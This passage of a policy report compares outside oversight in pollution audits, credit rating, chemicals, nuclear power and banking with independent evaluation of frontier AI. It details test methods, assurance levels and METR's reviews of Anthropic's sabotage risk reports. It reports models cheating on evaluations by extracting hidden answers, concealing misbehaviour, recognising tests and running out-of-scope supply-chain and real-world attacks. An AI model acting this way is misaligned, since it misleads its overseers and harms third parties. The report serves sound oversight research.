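Frontier developers likewise choose who examines them. Back-checks would be easy to copy for model tests, since a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same job in the first year, whereas few evaluators can review a developer from the inside and each needs time to learn the developer's systems. For settings like that, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

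AI also lacks a settled standard. Gujarat's limit for particulates is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two honest inspectors with the same equipment should get similar readings. No such number exists for a model's tendency to deceive, so if an evaluator and a back-checker get different results, it might only be because they defined deception differently. AI evaluations do share one weakness with the Gujarat audits, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, much as plants that knew the audit dates in advance could run their pollution controls for the day.

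### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors rely on the grades, but the borrower who issues the debt usually chooses and pays the agency. This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, drew heavy criticism after 2008, when many top-graded mortgage securities had turned out to be bad.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues help separate the effect of conflicts of interest from ordinary error. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors in slices). The team that monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by borrowers and one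 paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but ignorance alone would not produce either pattern.

In the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight, according to Duflo and colleagues. They accept that concentration gives auditors better incentives, and a few well-known agencies might be expected to protect their reputations. METR and Apollo are also well known in a small field. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it has less reason to flatter them than a rating agency has to flatter the companies it rates. But it still needs their permission for access, so an evaluator can depend on a developer that doesn't pay it.

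Reforms to credit rating left the central problem in place, which was that borrowers chose their raters. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree that borrowers would pay for ratings upfront, which made it harder to withhold the fee until a good grade arrived. Later federal legislation restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

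### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had reason to police themselves after 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. At the end of the 1980s the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, and in its early years the programme required no outside checks and had no real penalty for falling short.

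King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using data on toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They found no sign that membership made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants in their line of business. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, as one would expect if some cared more about being known as members than about meeting the obligations.

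Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so the slower improvement may reflect what kind of company joined, and it does not show that Responsible Care made pollution worse. The study is evidence against the idea that companies will follow a code they have signed because their peers have signed it too. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

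Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published two later papers, both in 2013. One also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but the other found that they had fewer accidents. If both are right, the companies' shared reputation may have restrained them where it was at stake. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a steady discharge into a river rarely does either. By analogy, a voluntary norm among AI developers might do more to prevent another Hugging Face break-in than to slow the improvement of models, which produces no single event for the public to blame on the industry.

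Safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care codes in that each company commits itself to good practice and largely judges its own performance. One advantage frontier developers have over the chemical companies is that there are only a handful of them, and they watch each other closely. The chemical trade association had well over a hundred members, so a laggard could go unnoticed.

### The nuclear operators' institute

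People who believe in self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The utilities reasoned that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. Rees took the title of his 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea.

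INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks on site, watching operators work, interviewing them and comparing what it sees with INPO's written criteria. The plant then gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The loaned inspectors know the job, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

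The grades are confidential, so plant managers can speak more freely than they would if a newspaper might print their answers. But the chief executives hear the plants compared at a private meeting of people whose opinion they care about. INPO also shares reports with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, on condition that the commission doesn't publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold such reports from the public, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering the information.

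A bad grade also costs money. The utilities insure much of their property through a mutual company they own together, which considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. The insurer has good reason to care, since every member helps pay for an accident at any one plant.

INPO works alongside a regulator that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting lasting improvement. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board over its management, and the top executives soon left. INPO got results that a regulator alone might not have, because it could tell the board in detail what was wrong with the people in charge, but the board listened only after the commission had closed the plant.

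It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the 1980s and 1990s, but the commission was tightening its rules in the same years. Every operator had joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The evidence for INPO is therefore a trend and histories such as Peach Bottom, which is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat trial.

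Frontier AI developers, like INPO's members, are few, and to some extent they also fear a disaster that would hurt them all. The biggest difference is competition. In INPO's early years, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so their managers lost nothing by helping other plants run better, and they kept their customers when a reactor was idle. An AI developer that stops for three months may permanently lose customers. Reactors were also a familiar technology by then, and INPO could base its criteria on long experience of operating them.

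Copying INPO's confidentiality would not be enough for AI either. INPO's private reports go to executives, an insurer and a regulator, who can all act on them. The results of METR's private tests of GPT-4 reached no one outside OpenAI who could do so. Insurers could fill that role. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. Insurers would then have a reason to ask what evaluators had found.

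### Examiners inside banks

Banking is the closest precedent for embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the industries with on-site inspection, along with nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing. Government examiners work on site at the largest American banks throughout the year. They see loan files, internal models and management papers that no investor sees, and the banks have no right to refuse them access.

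The access seems worth having. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a research conference held with the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, summarises two lines of work. In one, researchers find that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner, and that enforcement actions restrain risk-taking. In the other, researchers find that examiners' ratings partly reflect public data but also add private information that the market lacks, and add more of it when examiners work on site and close to the bank. Stricter supervision also makes credit harder to get, because supervisors intervene earlier.

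When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer spent the weekend on what Tarullo (2026) calls extraordinary measures to stop the panic from spreading. A congressional committee later held a hearing entitled "A Failure of Supervision". The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. The supervisors had access, findings and legal authority, and the bank still didn't change course in time. Evaluators who work at a developer's invitation have less power to get problems fixed.

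Bank examinations can also be slow, occupying up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, with much drafting and redrafting. The fixed procedure makes it hard to cut corners, but also hard to deal quickly with a small problem or a new one. Twelve weeks is a short time for a bank, but a pacing norm in frontier AI may not survive a delay that long. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the underlying facts change, and would use automated monitoring between periodic deep reviews.

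Examiners who stay for years may also come to see things as the bank does. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* says this problem, regulatory capture, tends to affect continuous supervision in both finance and nuclear power. It is likely to be worse in AI, where evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of researchers. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between the two, in either direction. That would help with independence but make it even harder for evaluators to find staff.

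### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Four conditions recur in these cases. There are few firms, which makes cheating easier to notice. The firms share a reputation, which gives each a stake in the others' conduct. A regulator can step in to punish violations, and a settled standard lets everyone agree on what counts as one.

| | Few firms | Shared reputation | Regulator in reserve | Settled standard |
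|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's factories | No | Little | Yes | Yes, numerical limits |
| Credit ratings | Few agencies, many borrowers | Little | Weak before 2008 | No, each agency has its own scale |
| Responsible Care | No | Strong after Bhopal | For pollution law, not for the code | Broad codes of practice |
| Nuclear operators | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Banks | No | Strong in a panic | Yes | Partly, with much left to judgement |
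| Frontier AI | Yes | Partial | Limited and recent | No |

The entry for AI's reputation is debatable. Anthropic and OpenAI have welcomed embedded evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. This suggests that AI companies expect to be judged together, but general support doesn't commit a company to anything. A developer can also try to win customers by presenting itself as the safe one, and it could then gain from a rival's embarrassment.

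In the table, outside inspection worked best where a regulator could impose penalties. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and these are famous ones that may not be representative. Still, anyone who expects voluntary norms to slow AI developers without a regulator needs a precedent other than INPO, the usual candidate.

Scholars who make these comparisons for AI disagree about how much the state should do. Brundage and colleagues would leave auditing to private firms and nonprofits, under standard terms that stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Like Gujarat's back-checks, this would discipline auditors,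 but it leaves open who would discipline developers.

Others would send public officials into AI companies. Charnock and colleagues cite Werbach and Conti-Brown's *Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) among the papers arguing that AI could learn from industries with on-site review. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, an earlier article by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, describes bank supervision as a way for government and banks to manage risk together. In its account, officials rely on discretion as well as fixed rules because the public is left with whatever risk the banks don't control. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, makes a related case for AI and stresses that supervisors need the power to demand information and the freedom to decide what to do with it.

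The choice between auditing and supervision depends largely on the lack of a standard. An auditor needs something to check a company against, while a supervisor can tell a company that a practice looks dangerous before anyone has written a rule about it. That favours supervision while the technology is changing this fast. But supervision relies on discretion, and Wills concedes that supervisors can wield real power with limited accountability. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, objects more bluntly. It attacks two Wharton School professors who had called bank supervision the best framework for the most advanced AI companies, and doubts that yet another body of experts would do better than the agencies it is supposed to improve on.

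Developers can't create a supervisor by agreeing among themselves, because a supervisor's power to compel comes from law. They could, however, give an evaluator a position closer to INPO's. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an assessment agreement should state in advance when an evaluator may take a serious concern to a government body, if the developer's board has failed to deal with it. A developer could sign such a clause now, but it would restrain the developer only if the government body had the authority and staff to act.

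## Tests of models: what outside testing can show

Unlike the inspectors in Gujarat, evaluators of AI models usually have to build their own tests, and their results depend on choices that the final score doesn't show. Those choices matter for any norm of restraint because what a developer must do under its safety framework depends largely on test results.

### How an outside test works

The developer first supplies a checkpoint, usually through a software interface. Before a release, this is often an early version, and the choice of version can change the result. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer checkpoint later completed it in 6 of 10. Epoch AI,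 a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes part of a public argument about Mythos Preview to people confusing different versions. Some had results from an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected partners was much stronger.

Developers and evaluators also have to agree on which safeguards stay on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that block such requests. An evaluator measuring what the model can do needs both safeguards removed, since a refusal would look like inability, but they need to stay on for a test of what a criminal could get from the public product. OpenAI says its outside testers in cybersecurity and biology have tried models both with and without safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's reasoning, which may reveal sandbagging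 (deliberate underperformance on a test).

AISI has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which the model must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes dozens of steps. Biology is harder to score automatically. For GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists try their own scenarios on a version that answers any request and rate how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

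The evaluator also tries to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. It connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and keep working over many steps, and gives it a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A small budget or a poorly designed scaffold makes a model look safer than it is. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges in April, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

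Evaluators run each task several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They check the records for cheating and broken equipment, calculate success rates and write a report, which the developer may review before publication.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would take to do it. METR runs the model on software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, fits a curve to the success rates, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

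When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's score depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

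| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 per cent, which suggests a time horizon shorter than the task. Counting it as success gives 70 per cent, which suggests a horizon longer than the task. Discarding the four cheating runs leaves three successes out of six, which suggests a horizon equal to the length of the task.

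METR considered none of its three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. All three methods also depend on catching the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often it occurs.

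METR got a more ordinary result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom when METR counted cheating as failure, and nearly 900 times when it discarded the cheating runs.

This much uncertainty would make a norm about the speed of development very hard to check. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete with 80 per cent reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the length at 50 per cent reliability grows at the same rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 19 months of progress.

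METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test provided little evidence for it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Mythos Preview. AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4 in these tests, although METR had found it the worst for cheating among the public models METR had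 tested, so a model's rank probably depends a good deal on the test.

Asking the models afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts for every capability result they publish. To the best of their knowledge, none of those results came from cheating, but they could have missed some.

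### When the tests are too easy

METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", because just 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, evaluators have too few failures to tell where its ability ends.

AISI reached a similar limit. Only six tasks in its suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task. With no cap on tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the results understate what the new ones can do.

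The overall direction is more reliable than any single score. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump, which someone monitoring a pledge to slow down would want to know.

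Harder tests take time to build, and models may soon solve them. AISI spent five months on a range called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that November, solved it on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some tests still include unsolved challenges. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra objectives involving real, current software, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard challenges but none solved in the "Elite" class.

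When models can already do a test's hardest tasks, the test can still show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but it can't show that a model is below a threshold set higher than those tasks.

### What AISI's cyber tests found in 2026

The Last Ones, the simulated network that Mythos Preview attacked in April, is small and weakly defended. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Cooling Tower is a second range that focuses on industrial control systems. Zero Energy is better defended, and AISI did not plant a route into it.

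| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

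A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. The first version's failure to finish Cooling Tower is further evidence that the newer one was better. The Zero Energy results leave less doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 probably has a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under those conditions (the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence).

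Small gaps on the short tasks also deserve caution. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6. AISI had earlier reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview on its expert-level tasks. The two reports on Mythos Preview therefore differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models.

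When models succeed on every run, evaluators can still compare them by time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against targets outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were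 in scope.

AISI said the main limitation of this result was that the model may have noticed signs it was in a simulation and behaved differently. This could have made its behaviour worse rather than better, since a model may see no harm in attacking targets it believes are imaginary. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

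Hiding a test from a model is difficult. AISI once put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded.

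METR noticed similar reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It took some comfort from the fact that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, since the monitoring would then probably also catch something worse. By the same argument, a later model with a clean record could be a cause for concern, because training might have taught it either to behave or to avoid getting caught. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot show which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

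Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. If he is right, evaluation awareness distorts today's scores but does not yet hide such a goal. Researchers would need to gather new evidence for each generation of models.

### How long evaluators get

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra's abilities in biology before release. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit that schedule, but then received four days. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

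AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve runs of median length would take nearly eight days if done one after another, so AISI presumably ran several at once. Reading the transcripts, investigating odd results and repeating faulty runs are harder to speed up, and AISI warns that pressure to keep pace with releases may leave too little time for the checks a reliable result needs.

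The public may also learn the results too late to influence a release. AISI published its Zero Energy findings on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Its supply-chain results for GPT-6 Astra appeared on 28 September, 25 days after that model's release began. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but customers and rivals could not have used them to object before the releases.

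### From the tested model to the system in use

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had tighter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about what ordinary customers could do with the product, but it is less relevant to someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards.

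The range was also easier than a well-run company's network. It had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections and used software updates from before September 2026. A configuration error placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

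Other differences mean the test may understate the danger. A larger token budget, a better scaffold or a skilled person guiding the model could improve its performance. Real deployments may also involve many agents working together, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies evaluation, told NPR that each step from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation.

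Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. AISI gave agents live internet access in one cyber challenge so that their conditions would be closer to a human attacker's. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

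Testing an open-weight model without safeguards comes close to actual use, because anyone can download the model and remove its protections. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Evaluators inside companies that join a pacing agreement lack information about developers outside it. Outside tests can supply some of that information, but they can't reveal models that those developers have trained and not released.

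### What a test can refute

These limits make it hard to prove that a model is safe, but they matter less for disproving a claim that it is. If a developer claims that its model cannot complete an attack on a hardened network, one genuine success disproves it. A failure shows only that the model did not complete the attack with the budget, scaffold and instructions it was given.

Tests of behaviour, too, can refute a general claim about a model more easily than they can establish one. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra produced 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results can both be correct because the settings differed, but AISI's refutes any general claim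 that GPT-6 Astra is better behaved. OpenAI had already warned in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of 34 in 54,218, an evaluator who runs 100 tasks has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing it even once. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs, an evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs, and the result would hold only for the conditions tested. Developers can do far more runs than evaluators can, so outsiders have good reason to examine the developer's data as well.

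An apparent refutation can also be wrong, because undetected cheating may make a model look capable of something it can't do. The configuration error in Zero Energy means the result shows what the models could do from inside a network, but not whether they could have broken in from outside.

Tests can show that a model can do some specified thing, but they can't show that it is safe. A norm can take account of this by having developers promise to pause if outside evaluators find a specified capability, rather than to release only once tests have shown the model to be safe. However, this promise doesn't require a pause when a test finds nothing, so a developer in a hurry would gain by giving evaluators a weaker checkpoint, a smaller budget or fewer days. The promise therefore needs to include minimum conditions for the test.

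### Standards for a good test

AEF-1 is one attempt to set such conditions. Evaluators who follow it answer a list of questions about how they ran the test and any conflicts of interest they have. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. Government institutes from several countries met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice in evaluation.

OpenAI issued its own playbook in May 2026. A developer knows a great deal about how to get the best performance out of its models, so OpenAI's advice on that subject is useful. But evaluators would use the playbook to test models that OpenAI sells, so OpenAI has an interest in a standard that is easy to meet. Its playbook should therefore carry less weight than a standard from people who have no model to release.

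Outsiders can also check a developer's methods when they can't repeat its tests. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to do that. OpenAI instead shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks and changed the procedure in response to some of their suggestions. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

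For an ordinary test, the cases from 2026 suggest a short list of things that every report should state:

- which checkpoint the evaluator tested, and how it differs from the released model;
- which safeguards were off;
- how many days and tokens the evaluator had, and whether performance was still improving at the limit;
- how many runs it started, completed and discarded;
- what the score would be under other reasonable treatments of cheating;
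- any faults in the set-up that came to light afterwards.

METR and AISI already disclose much of this. Disclosure lets readers discount a weak test, but it doesn't improve the test. SecureBio could report that it had 16 fewer business days than AEF-1 says are often necessary, but the standard is voluntary, so SecureBio could not use it to make OpenAI provide them.

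## Reviews and investigations that used inside information

Even a well-run test covers only the model that a developer hands over, and much of the risk may lie elsewhere in the company. Developers use AI agents to write their own code and run their own experiments, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product has. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly assess the risks from these agents through an interface, because they depend on the live systems the agents work in and on how well the developer monitors the agents. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Pre-release tests of OpenAI's products would not have covered that model.

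Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for a finding that is right about one part of a company and misleading about the whole. They describe four ways to make one:

- The evaluator examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal model or a preview for business partners goes unexamined.
- The developer loosens a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result describes a system that no longer exists.
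- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat works through a long chain of smaller steps.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

An evaluator needs information from inside the company to avoid these errors. How much it can conclude depends on how much information it gets and whether it can check any of it.

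### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance are a way of stating how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an interface, and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
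| 2, moderate | Months at least; internal logs, safety documents and interviews across departments | Negligence; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine any concern | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
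| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that are new to the designers |

At level 2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself rather than on the company's claims. For example, it reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. An auditor at level 1 might report that it found no evidence of a dangerous capability in three weeks, while one at level 2 could report that the company followed its own release procedure.

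Level 1 might cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 a million dollars or more, and the top two levels several million a year. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain, but even the highest is small for a frontier developer. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if developers and funders began investing heavily soon.

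### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at level 1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had considered nine ways this could happen with Claude Opus 4, such as the model corrupting its successors' training data. It judged the overall risk very low, mainly because it believed the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

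METR read the full report without redactions. It also read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions the review depended on. It then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, including how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. The review belongs at level 1 because its evidence still consisted largely of documents and statements from Anthropic.

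METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and about all nine routes to sabotage, but it only mostly agreed with two of Anthropic's three main reasons. Its largest objection was that Opus 4 could have bad tendencies that it acts on "instinctually", without writing out any reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal them. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

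Anthropic improved the argument in its report during METR's review, although the models it covered were already on the market. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Because some of the remaining issues were new, Anthropic may have resolved more than the 11 that the totals suggest. At METR's request, Anthropic also added some information about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and other models. METR compared the redacted and full versions of the report and found the redactions reasonable.

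METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had an unredacted copy and other internal materials. As before, Anthropic redacted text from the public version if it could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit.

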